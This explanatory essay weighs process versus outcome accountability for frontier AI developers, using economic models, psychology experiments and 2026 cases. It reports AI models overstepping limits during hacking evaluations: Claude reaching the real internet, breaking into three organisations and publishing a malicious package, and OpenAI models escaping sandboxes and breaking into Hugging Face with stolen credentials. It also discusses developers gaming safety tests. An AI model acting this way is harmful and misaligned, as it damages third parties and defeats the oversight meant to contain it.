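# Should AI developers be held accountable for safety processes or for outcomes?

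## What it means to answer for a process or for an outcome

Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences. An AI developer may have to answer for how it manages risk, such as which tests it ran, which safeguards it installed and who approved a release. It may also have to answer for what its systems do, by paying damages or penalties when they hurt someone. Legislators, courts and researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of accountability should carry, especially for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

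The disagreement is clearest when one developer follows its published safety rules and its model still causes harm, while another ignores its rules and no harm results. Two events in 2026 came close to this.

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack so that it can design safeguards before release. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that worked with it on the tests, had left the connection open. In one run Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the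 registry removed it. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. The harm came from a safety measure, but the case matches the first developer only loosely because Anthropic did not state whether it had kept to its published safety rules throughout.

The other event was OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own rules require for a model this capable at hacking. OpenAI disputes this. It says the wording of its rules is ambiguous and reads them as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model can also work on its own for long periods, which it believes GPT-5.3-Codex cannot do. Nolan reported no harm from the release.

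Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic kept every rule and OpenAI broke one. Only Anthropic would be held accountable if results were all that counted, and only OpenAI if conduct were. Judging conduct alone ignores the harm to the organisations that Claude broke into, which the test's good purpose does not reduce. Judging results alone excuses a developer that skips a safeguard without mishap, and that developer may skip it again with a more dangerous model.

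### Process, outcome and hybrid accountability

Process accountability means having to justify how one made a decision or managed a risk, whatever the result, while outcome accountability means having to answer for the result, whatever the method. The distinction is much older than AI. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the same debate in several professions, including whether schools should judge teachers by their lesson plans or by their pupils' test scores, and whether intelligence agencies should judge analysts by how rigorously they weigh evidence or by how often they are right.

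Under hybrid accountability, a person or company is judged on both process and outcomes. Patil and colleagues observe that most real systems are hybrids that lean one way or the other. For example, an investment firm may cap the risks its managers can take and reward the returns they earn within the cap. Combining the two does not guarantee the benefits of both. In research on teams rewarded for both individual and collective results, members often coped with the conflict by pursuing one goal at the expense of the other.

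Process accountability varies from tight to loose. At the tight end, someone prescribes each step, as on an assembly line, and the worker answers for any departure. At the loose end, a person only has to explain a decision to an audience whose views they do not know. Professional guidelines fall somewhere between. For example, a trainee doctor works through a recommended method of diagnosis but decides which parts of it suit the patient.

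Most laboratory experiments have used the loose kind of process accountability, in which people cannot guess what their audience wants to hear. They therefore look for the most broadly defensible position, and Patil and colleagues think this explains much of why process accountability does so well in the laboratory. But workplaces usually have known norms about good procedure, so the easiest way to satisfy an evaluator may be to follow standard practice, even when it is poor. A duty to follow one's own published safety rules, such as the one in California's SB 53, is loose while the company is choosing the rules and becomes tight once it has published them.

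### The ladder from process to harm

Between a company's procedures and the damage its products do lie several things that a regulator can measure. They form a ladder.

At the lowest level of accountability, the only issue is whether the developer did what it was supposed to do. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document committing it to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law, and it did assess the models under a different internal framework. Settling that dispute doesn't require knowing how the models behaved.

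Intermediate outcomes are higher up. These are measured results short of harm, usually test results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. A regulator could go further and set a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of hacking requests that get past a model's safeguards.

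Near misses are intermediate outcomes too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports this incident but is mainly about a worse one. During a test of their hacking ability, other OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because this was an attack on a third party, it counts as a final outcome.

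Where an event belongs on the ladder depends on which harm is being considered. The break-in plainly harmed Hugging Face, but under a rule about catastrophes it was a near miss. California's law did not require OpenAI to report it because, as KQED explained, the reporting duty covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety tests of this sort. A rule that holds developers accountable for outcomes therefore needs to specify which outcomes it covers.

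Real-world outcomes are closer than test results to what the public cares about, but information about them arrives late and, for the worst harms, perhaps only once. Test results are available for every model, but they are only a proxy for the danger. According to Nolan, OpenAI has conceded that it has no definitive way to assess how long a model can work autonomously and relies on proxies. A developer held accountable for a proxy has some reason to improve its results on that proxy, even if the danger stays the same.

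### The employee, the company and the auditor

The Anthropic incidents also raise the question of who should answer. Somebody set up a network connection, or failed to check it, for tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular as its partner. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering custom of reviewing a failure without looking for an individual to punish. By accepting blame as a company and sparing its staff, Anthropic made a choice about who should be held accountable.

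Arguments about AI accountability often fail to distinguish between the employee who decides, the company, and the auditor who checks the company. Most experiments study volunteers in the employee's position, who make judgments knowing that an interviewer will ask for reasons or that their pay will depend on accuracy. Most laws apply to the company. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), imposes duties and fines on developers, and it covers employees chiefly by barring developers from punishing them for reporting danger.

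Auditors also need to answer to someone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It is modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. An auditor could also answer for either process (whether it disclosed its financial ties and examined what it promised to examine) or outcome (whether it approved a company that later failed).

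How the law holds a company accountable does not determine how the company holds its employees accountable. A company that must pay for all the damage it does may still manage its engineers by checklist, and one with a legal duty to follow procedures may still promote the people who ship products fastest. So even if the experiments show that individuals reason more carefully when they have to explain themselves, it does not follow that fining a company for breaching a safety framework will make it more careful, because the fine affects the people who make decisions only through lawyers, managers and pay.

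### The legal and regulatory terms

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. OpenAI calls its main one the Preparedness Framework. A framework is only a promise unless a statute requires the developer to follow it, as SB 53 does. Breaking it is then a process violation, which carries a penalty whether or not anyone gets hurt.

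In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety claims or practices. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification (confirming that a particular claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it). They count an examination as a frontier AI audit only if the auditor has deep access to non-public information. Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring annual independent audits of large AI companies, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Audits mostly examine processes, though an auditor who tests the models directly is measuring intermediate outcomes.

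Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so it depends on both process and outcome. The court examines the developer's conduct, and *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) presents negligence as a way of shifting attention from AI systems to the people who build them. But no case begins until someone has suffered harm, so a careless developer whose model happens to harm no one pays no damages. A developer who took reasonable care also pays none, even if its model caused harm. Following its own published rules does not prove that a developer took reasonable care, since the rules may have been too weak.

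California's lawsuit against OpenAI is similar, although the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for negligence. The Hugging Face attack led to the suit, but much of the argument is about OpenAI's conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. The complaint also cites near misses, alleging that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

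Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. It is the closest legal equivalent to pure outcome accountability. *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill before the Rhode Island General Assembly, would apply it to AI developers, subject to some defences.

By contrast, a safe harbour legally protects a party that has followed a specified process, even if the result is harmful. One bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have excused a developer from liability even for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The value of such a rule depends on the quality of the protocol.

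Process rules and outcome rules also affect each other. For example, the same audit report could help either side in a lawsuit. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted in a report on AI accountability that disclosures can make it easier for injured people to bring cases, and that information about defensible processes can help developers who are sued.

### The main case for each side

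Those who favour process accountability argue that results depend partly on luck, so a rule that judges only by results rewards and punishes people for things they could not control. Such a rule also doesn't tell people how to achieve good results. With frontier AI, they also worry that the worst harms may be beyond repair by the time anyone can sue. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating and reducing those risks properly.

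The case for holding developers accountable for outcomes starts with how easy it is to fake a process. A company can write the documents, hold the meetings and run the tests without becoming any safer, which Patil and colleagues call "cosmetic compliance". When something goes wrong, it can use the paperwork to argue that it followed best practice. People who must deliver results have a reason to look for methods that the rules don't yet include, and the rules in such a young field are bound to be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI adds a political argument. A regulator who approves products in advance has to decide which risks are acceptable, and experts disagree wildly about the risks of AI. Liability doesn't require that agreement because it assigns responsibility after the event.

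Whether people favor process or outcome accountability seems to depend a good deal on whom they distrust. Patil and colleagues describe a 2013 field study in which American managers tended to want strict outcome accountability for groups they suspected of opportunism. Liberals tended to want it for corporate personnel managers, and conservatives for public school teachers. When told that teachers had manipulated test scores under outcome accountability, liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives took the cheating as proof that the system should be stricter. When the cheats were corporate managers, the two groups swapped arguments. Distrust of AI companies or regulators may similarly affect which kind of accountability people favor for AI developers.

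There is better evidence, some of it more closely related to AI than the rest. Economists have modelled how each kind of rule affects the incentives of those whose activities endanger others. Psychologists have compared how well people judge, how much risk they take and how they assign blame. Field researchers have studied doctors who practise under the threat of lawsuits, and industries in which governments regulated processes and companies hired their own auditors. The most direct evidence comes from AI developers' own frameworks, audits and court cases, but it is also the most limited. California's duty to comply with a published framework, for example, took effect only in January 2026.

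## What economic theory predicts

Economists treat accountability as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The standard example is an employer and an employee, but a regulator and an AI developer also fit. The principal can't see everything the agent does, so the agent may take less care than the principal wants, which economists call moral hazard. Much of the theory is about whether the principal should reward and penalize the agent for results, for conduct, or for both.

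### When evidence about conduct helps

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a principal who already sees the result should also use evidence of what the agent did. In his model, the agent chooses how hard to work, and the result depends on both effort and luck. Tying pay to the result gives the agent a reason to work, but it also makes the agent's pay depend on luck. A risk-averse agent wants extra pay for bearing that risk, so strong incentives are expensive.

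The best contract uses the result much as a statistician would. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives a version in which effort is either high or low. Let f_H(x) be the probability of result x under high effort and f_L(x) its probability under low effort. The best payment s(x) then satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

where u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar and λ and μ are positive constants. The left side rises as pay rises. If a result is likelier under low effort than under high effort, the bracket is negative and the agent earns less than a flat wage would pay. If the result is likelier under high effort, the agent earns a bonus.

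Now suppose that the principal also has a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. The same formula applies, with the joint probability of x and y replacing the probability of x. Pay should depend on y if and only if the ratio does, which happens when y adds information about effort beyond what the result x reveals. This is called the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can be valuable if it costs nothing to collect and use, because the contract can give it a small weight.

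In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs, but the machine may also fail because of a part he doesn't look after. If an inspection can show which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the fault was outside his control. Evidence about the cause therefore protects a careful agent from some bad luck, and the principal can motivate him while exposing him to less risk.

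The informativeness principle mostly supports holding developers accountable for both process and outcomes. Accountability for process alone is best if the principal can observe conduct perfectly and knows what the right conduct is, because the outcome then adds no information. Accountability for outcomes alone is best if evidence about conduct adds no information beyond the outcome itself. Between those extremes, the contract should include both, but the principle doesn't determine how much weight each should get or whether a particular audit is worth its price.

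Holmström suggests two ways to inspect less often. The principal can investigate conduct only after a bad result, roughly as a court does in a negligence case, or inspect at random. If an inspection reveals conduct precisely and the penalty can be high enough, even a very small chance of inspection is sufficient.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the study of moral hazard. The principle depends on the agent's dislike of risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk neutral and so cares only about the average payoff. The principal can then let the agent keep all the gains and bear all the losses, and the agent will weigh them correctly without supervision. Strict liability relies on the same idea. A large company whose shareholders hold many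 other investments may be close to risk neutral about ordinary losses, so the argument for process evidence is weaker for such a company than for its employees. But this reasoning requires that the company can bear the whole loss, which it may be unable to do in a catastrophe.

### Why a clean record proves little

When harms are rare, outcomes are a poor guide to a firm's conduct. Suppose one firm has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and another has a 0.1% chance. The riskier firm has a 90.4% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99^10), and the safer firm has a 99.0% chance (0.999^10). A regulator who initially thought a firm equally likely to be either kind should, after ten accident-free years, raise the probability that it is the safer kind from 50% to about 52%. The regulator would need to see roughly 250 accident-free years to reach odds of ten to one that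 the firm is the safer kind.

An accident is much stronger evidence than a clean year, because it is ten times as likely at the riskier firm in any given year. In Holmström's formula, the bracket is about +0.009 for a clean year and −9 for an accident. The best contract would therefore offer almost no reward for a clean year and impose an enormous penalty after an accident. Holmström discusses a related example by the economist James Mirrlees, in which ever harsher punishments for ever rarer results come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome. The example, which Holmström calls extremely unrealistic, requires that a worse punishment always be available, but a company cannot pay a larger penalty once it is bankrupt.

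Intermediate outcomes, such as near misses, can help because they happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose near misses are thirty times as common as catastrophes at both firms, so that the yearly chance of one is 30% at the riskier firm and 3% at the safer firm. The riskier firm then has only a 2.8% chance of going ten years without a near miss, against 74% for the safer firm. A regulator who initially saw a 50% chance that a firm was the safer one would raise that to 96% after ten years without a near miss. This works only if near misses rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe and the firms report them.

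### What happens to the work nobody measures

A firm that is penalized for each reported near miss can avoid the penalty by preventing near misses or by not reporting them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the general problem of agents who have several duties, only some of which the principal can measure well. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher has a reason to work harder, but also to drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as encouraging curiosity or teaching pupils to write and speak well.

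With a single task, the best reward is a fraction α of the value of the work:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. The noisier the measurement, the weaker the reward should be. When two tasks compete for the agent's time, noise in measuring one also weakens the best reward for the other. Even if the principal can measure the volume of output perfectly, it should pay less than the full value of each unit when quality is hard to measure, because a strong reward for volume draws the agent's time away from quality. If quality is essential and the principal can't measure it at all, the best contract may be a flat wage, provided the agent will do some work without a bonus.

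Customers and investors can see when an AI developer releases a capable model, and they pay for it, but they have much more trouble seeing how safe it is. Holmström and Milgrom's result implies that a principal can get more safety either by rewarding it directly, even with an imperfect measure, or by weakening the rewards that compete with it. An AI company could weaken those rewards by not tying its engineers' bonuses to release dates, but a regulator has less control over what the market pays for.

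Holmström and Milgrom found that rules restricting what an agent may do can substitute for rewards, and are most useful where performance is hard to measure. Holmström argues that many bureaucratic rules exist for this reason, even though people resent them for discouraging initiative. By this reasoning, a ban on releasing a model before certain tests are complete may make sense because nobody can measure safety well enough to reward it.

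The same theory gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the tests. Suppose a developer can raise its score on a safety test either by making its model safer or by training the model to do well on that test, and that one unit of either kind of effort raises the score by one point. Only the first kind has any value, worth 1 per unit. Each kind of effort e costs the developer e²/2. If the developer is paid 1 per point, it puts in one unit of each kind. The safety improvement is worth 1 and the total cost is also 1, so there is no net benefit. If the developer is paid 0.5 per point, it puts in half a unit of each, for a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25. The weaker incentive is better, although half of the developer's effort still goes into gaming the test.

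Holmström's real examples follow this pattern. The American bank Wells Fargo set its branches demanding sales targets, and some managers opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. He also thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results probably contributed to its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since a slight delay in repairing a backup system can seem to carry almost no risk. Both examples involve rewards for commercial results, but the same logic helps explain cosmetic compliance, since safety documents are easier to count than the thinking that should go into them.

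Dividing the work may reduce the conflict. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards for performance, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. For an AI company, this would favour a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on releases. The team would still need the authority to delay releases, a question the model doesn't address.

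### When watching an expert backfires

Multitask theory concerns how strongly a principal should reward what it observes. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) showed that under some conditions a principal is better off not observing an agent's actions at all, even if observing them is free. The agents in his model are experts who want to seem competent. Their pay does not depend on results, and the principal keeps or replaces them based on how competent they seem.

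In his simplest example, a situation is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 0. An expert gets a private hint about which it is and chooses action 1 or 0, and the choice succeeds if it matches the state. Half of the experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A bad expert's hint is a coin toss. A good expert's hint is always right in state 1 but is a coin toss in state 0.

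Good experts therefore get the hint "1" more often than bad ones do. An expert who gets a "1" has a 3/5 chance of being good, compared with 1/3 for one who gets a "0". If experts follow their hints and the principal sees both the action and whether it succeeded, an expert who chooses 1 has a 2/3 chance of being good after success and a 1/2 chance after failure. An expert who chooses 0 has a 1/2 chance after success and no chance after failure, because a good expert would never have missed state 1. Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0 and sometimes looks better, so an expert with the hint "0" will ignore it. Everyone then makes the same choice, which is right half the time, and the principal learns nothing about who is good.

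If the principal sees only success or failure, an expert can look able only by succeeding. Following the hint gives the best chance of success, and experts who do so are right 5/8 of the time. The principal also learns about an expert's ability, since success raises the probability that the expert is good from 1/2 to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 2/5.

When the principal can see actions, experts conform if one hint is much better news about ability than the other. If good experts were also fairly reliable in state 0, getting a wrong hint no more than a quarter of the time, they could follow their hints even if the principal could see their actions. Prat found that revealing actions would then help, because the principal could judge ability more accurately.

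He also found that only the fear of failure deters experts from conforming, so the principal can safely see more of their actions when it sees the consequences more often. This is a problem for AI because process accountability is most attractive where catastrophes are too rare to judge a developer by, and there experts have the least to fear from conforming. An AI safety researcher with an unusual worry might run the tests that capable researchers are expected to run and keep quiet about the worry, knowing that events will probably never show whether it was justified.

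Prat's model, however, deals with judgment and reputation and leaves out the temptation to shirk. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a safeguard, a power Prat's principal lacks. His argument is strongest against publishing or grading experts' individual judgments, and weaker against checking whether a company did something it clearly should have done.

### Liability or safety regulation

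Legal scholars study a version of the same choice when they compare liability with safety regulation, which sets requirements in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which works better.

Whether to hold developers liable for outcomes or regulate their safety processes depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its activity better than a regulator does, liability lets the company use that knowledge, while a regulator may require the wrong precautions. AI developers know their own models and staff better than any government does. But they may not know much about how likely a catastrophe is, and a regulator that sees reports from several developers could learn things that no single company knows.

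Shavell's second factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. Damages beyond its means do not affect its decisions, so liability deters it too little. The third is whether anyone would sue successfully. Victims may not know who harmed them or be able to prove it, and harm spread thinly over many people may give none of them enough reason to go to court. If someone uses an AI model in a crime and is never caught, perhaps nobody will find out which model it was. Both problems are reasons to prefer regulation.

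The last factor is administrative cost, which is lower under liability because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. This advantage is smaller when there are few companies to check, as with frontier developers.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical lawsuits, and that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Catastrophic risks from AI are more like those hazards. A chatbot's bad advice to an identifiable customer is closer to the kind of harm that leads to an ordinary lawsuit, so the best mix of liability and direct constraints may depend on the kind of AI harm.

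### A company that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it may owe. Suppose a developer can spend $300 million on care that cuts the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1% to 0.1%. This lowers the expected harm from $1 billion to $100 million. The developer should take care, because society avoids $900 million in expected harm at a cost of $300 million.

Suppose, though, that the developer can pay at most $20 billion. Under strict liability it pays all of that if the harm occurs, so its expected payment is $200 million without care and $20 million with it. Care saves it $180 million but costs $300 million, so it doesn't take care. Under negligence a careful developer owes nothing, so care saves it the full $200 million, which is still less than the care costs.

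The developer starts to take care once it can pay about $33 billion in damages under strict liability (0.9% of $33.3 billion is $300 million), or $30 billion under negligence (1% of $30 billion is also $300 million).

| What the developer can pay | Its gain from care under strict liability | Its gain from care under negligence | Does it spend $300 million on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $180 million | $200 million | Under neither rule |
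| $32 billion | $288 million | $320 million | Only under negligence |
| $40 billion | $360 million | $400 million | Under both rules |
| $100 billion | $900 million | $1 billion | Under both rules |

The chance of escaping liability weakens deterrence in the same way. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion, but expected victims to win only one case in four, would gain $225 million from taking care under strict liability and $250 million under negligence. Because care costs more than either amount, this developer would skip it too.

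A penalty for breaching a process rule avoids much of this problem because it need not match the size of the harm. If a regulator requires the $300 million of care and catches every violation, any fine above $300 million is enough. If it catches half of them, the fine must exceed $600 million. A developer with $20 billion can pay either. But the regulator must know which precautions work and be able to tell whether the developer took them.

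Companies could also afford a tax on risk. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* compares liability with corrective taxes, which charge companies for the harm they are expected to cause. In this example, the tax would be $1 billion without care and $100 million with it. To set the tax, the government would need to know whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%, and accident records would hardly help.

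### How much of the activity takes place

Negligence does slightly better than strict liability in the table, but the table leaves out a weakness of negligence that Shavell (1980) analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Harm depends on how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. A careful driver who drives twice as far poses roughly twice the risk to pedestrians. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they cause, so liability gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they will skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

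Suppose that each release of a new model carries the risks in the example, and that a developer able to pay for any harm expects to earn $350 million from a release before paying for care. Care costs $300 million and leaves $100 million of expected harm, so society loses $50 million on the release. Under negligence, the developer takes care and owes nothing for any harm, so it expects to make $50 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm, so it would expect to lose $50 million and would cancel the release.

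A court could in principle find that releasing the model was itself negligent. But it would have to weigh all the model's benefits against a small chance of disaster, which is much harder than checking whether the developer ran a standard test. Under strict liability, the developer does this weighing instead of the court.

The argument holds only if the developer's earnings reflect the value of the release. If the public would gain $500 million from a model that earned its developer $350 million, strict liability would stop a worthwhile release. Strict liability also limits the amount of a dangerous activity only if the people doing it can pay for most of the harm. A developer with only $20 billion would skip the care, expect to pay $200 million in damages, and release the model for an expected profit of $150 million.

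### Using liability and regulation together

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two tools. In this model, regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information about the risk, and liability alone falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Neither tool is always better, and using both is generally better than using one.

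For example, a regulator can make the developer with $20 billion spend the $300 million on care that liability would not induce. Suppose the developer also knows of a $10 million precaution that the regulator has never heard of, and that would cut the remaining risk from 0.1% to 0.02%. The precaution would save society $80 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, it would save the developer $16 million in expected damages. That is a fifth of the benefit to society but more than the precaution costs, so the developer would take it.

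A safe harbour for companies that follow the regulator's rules would remove that incentive, and so would a negligence standard if courts treated compliance as reasonable care. The case for using both regulation and liability therefore depends on keeping some liability for companies that comply. To make up for the lost incentive, a safe harbour would need another benefit, such as persuading companies to accept stricter rules.

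### What the models leave out

The models assume that a company knows the odds and responds to them rationally. Suppose that the developer can pay the full $100 billion but wrongly believes that its risk without care is only 0.3%. It then thinks that care would save it $200 million and declines to spend $300 million. Liability does not correct the mistake until the harm has happened. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by much more than this, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to believe the lower ones. Executives' interests can also differ from the company's. An executive who expects to leave in two years, or who fears losing to a competitor, may care little about damages that the company might owe in ten.

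Negligence requires a standard of care, and in the simple models that standard is known. In the example, everyone knows that $300 million is the right amount to spend on care and knows what the money buys. In a young field, perhaps nobody knows which tests or safeguards are adequate. If the standard is vague, a developer may spend too much, because a little more care could spare it from paying any damages, or too little, in the hope that a court will accept what its competitors do.

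Courts in the basic model also judge without error. If they instead excused a careless developer 20% of the time and found a careful one negligent 10% of the time, the developer with $32 billion would gain only about $253 million from care under negligence, down from $320 million, and would stop taking care. Real courts may also err more often against developers, because people who know that harm occurred tend to judge the earlier decision more harshly. Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer was careful, but it still has to decide what caused the harm and put a dollar value on it.

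To isolate incentives, Shavell assumed in his 1980 comparison that everyone was risk neutral and that the legal system cost nothing to run. He counted only total benefits and losses, regardless of who bore them. By that measure, it makes no difference whether a developer or its victims pay for a disaster, but many people who want AI companies to be liable care a great deal about who pays.

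## Experiments on the quality of judgment

Economists mostly model how much care an agent will choose to take, while psychologists have tested whether the kind of accountability changes how well people judge. They usually give volunteers a task with a known right answer, tell some that they will have to explain how they decided and others that only their accuracy will count, and compare their performance. In the early experiments, process accountability led to better judgment, but later work has made this advantage look much less general, and in the largest experiment outcome accountability did better.

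### The early results in favour of process

Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a product that needs another $3 million to finish and will then earn only $2 million. The company should abandon it, because the $8 million is gone either way. Money that has been spent and can't be recovered is called a sunk cost, and people often carry on with a failing project because of it. In 1992 Simonson and Staw looked for ways to prevent this. Their participants decided how much more to commit to a failing course of action. Some expected an interview about how they had made the decision, and others expected to explain why the results had turned out well or badly. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, reports that the first group committed less and that Simonson and Staw called process accountability a "potent deescalation technique".

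FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, and records it as a failure. They first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with a stronger manipulation and more people. Neither experiment showed any effect of accountability, so there is now little reason to think that process accountability reduces escalation. The tendency to escalate may still be real, since *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for an older study by Staw on personal responsibility.

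Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people make probability judgments about other people's attitudes. The process group expected an interview about their method, while the outcome group had no interview but could earn money for accuracy. Process accountability did not make the judgments more accurate overall, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) recount in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In another it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true things than to false ones. People under process accountability were also more likely to use irrelevant information.

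Outcome accountability, meanwhile, made judgments noisier. A noisy judge might give two equally likely events probabilities of 40% and 80%, and so do worse than someone who gives both 60%. Some of the gap between the two accountable groups therefore seems to exist because outcome accountability made judgment worse. A comparison without a third, unaccountable group would not have shown this.

In Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), participants judged job interviewees, and the researchers compared these judgments with supervisors' ratings of the interviewees' job performance. Participants who expected to explain their procedure in an interview afterward paid closer attention and made more valid judgments. The outcome group expected to be interviewed about why they had succeeded or failed, and believed the standard was the verdict of experts, whom the researchers had invented.

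Psychologists have offered several explanations for these results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability causes stress because people can't fully control results. Sluga found only one experiment that measured stress, and stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also thought that outcome accountability gives people no guidance on how to reach the goal, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. But most laboratory versions of process accountability give hardly any guidance either. The best-supported explanation is that people who have to explain themselves think more carefully, though the evidence for this is mixed too. One eye-tracking study found that these people searched harder for information, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in the information people looked up.

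### Tasks on which the advantage disappears

If process accountability works by making people think more analytically, it should help only where analysis is the right approach. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) tested this in three experiments. Participants estimated a quantity from several clues, which psychologists call cues, and the experiments compared two kinds of task.

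In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues showed people pictures of imaginary bugs and asked how toxic each one was, on a scale from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre. Four visible features, such as the length of the legs, each had a value from 0 to 5, and the toxicity was

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

One more step of x₁ always adds 4, whatever the rest of the bug looks like.

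In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on the others. For example, two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so a doctor who just adds up a separate score for each drug will miss the danger. In the configural version of the bug task, the formula also multiplied features together. Raising x₁ by one step then added less than 0.5 to the result when x₂ and x₃ were both zero, but about 6 when both were at their maximum. OpenAI similarly treats the danger as configural when it interprets its own safety rules as requiring the extra safeguards for a model skilled at hacking only if the model can also work alone for long periods.

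de Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability beat outcome accountability on elemental tasks but had no such advantage on configural ones. They think that it helps people work out how much each cue matters and add up the effects. That method fails when the cues interact, and people do better by recalling similar cases, a skill that process accountability leaves unchanged. The benefit also varied with participants' analytical intelligence and thinking style. Patil and colleagues describe the configural result more strongly, as a gain from outcome accountability. But de Langhe and colleagues claimed only that the process advantage did not extend to configural tasks, and Hoffmann and colleagues likewise describe the two groups as equally accurate there.

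Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to help on the elemental bug task and hurt on the configural one, by pushing people to add up cues when they should not. They ran the configural version with 144 people in Berlin. Each person judged 250 bugs and learned the right answer after each one. One group had to justify 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, well enough for a stranger to reproduce them. The better a stranger could do so, the higher the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group only broke down 20 judgments into the contribution of each feature, and a third group did neither. All three groups then judged 15 new bugs four times each, without feedback.

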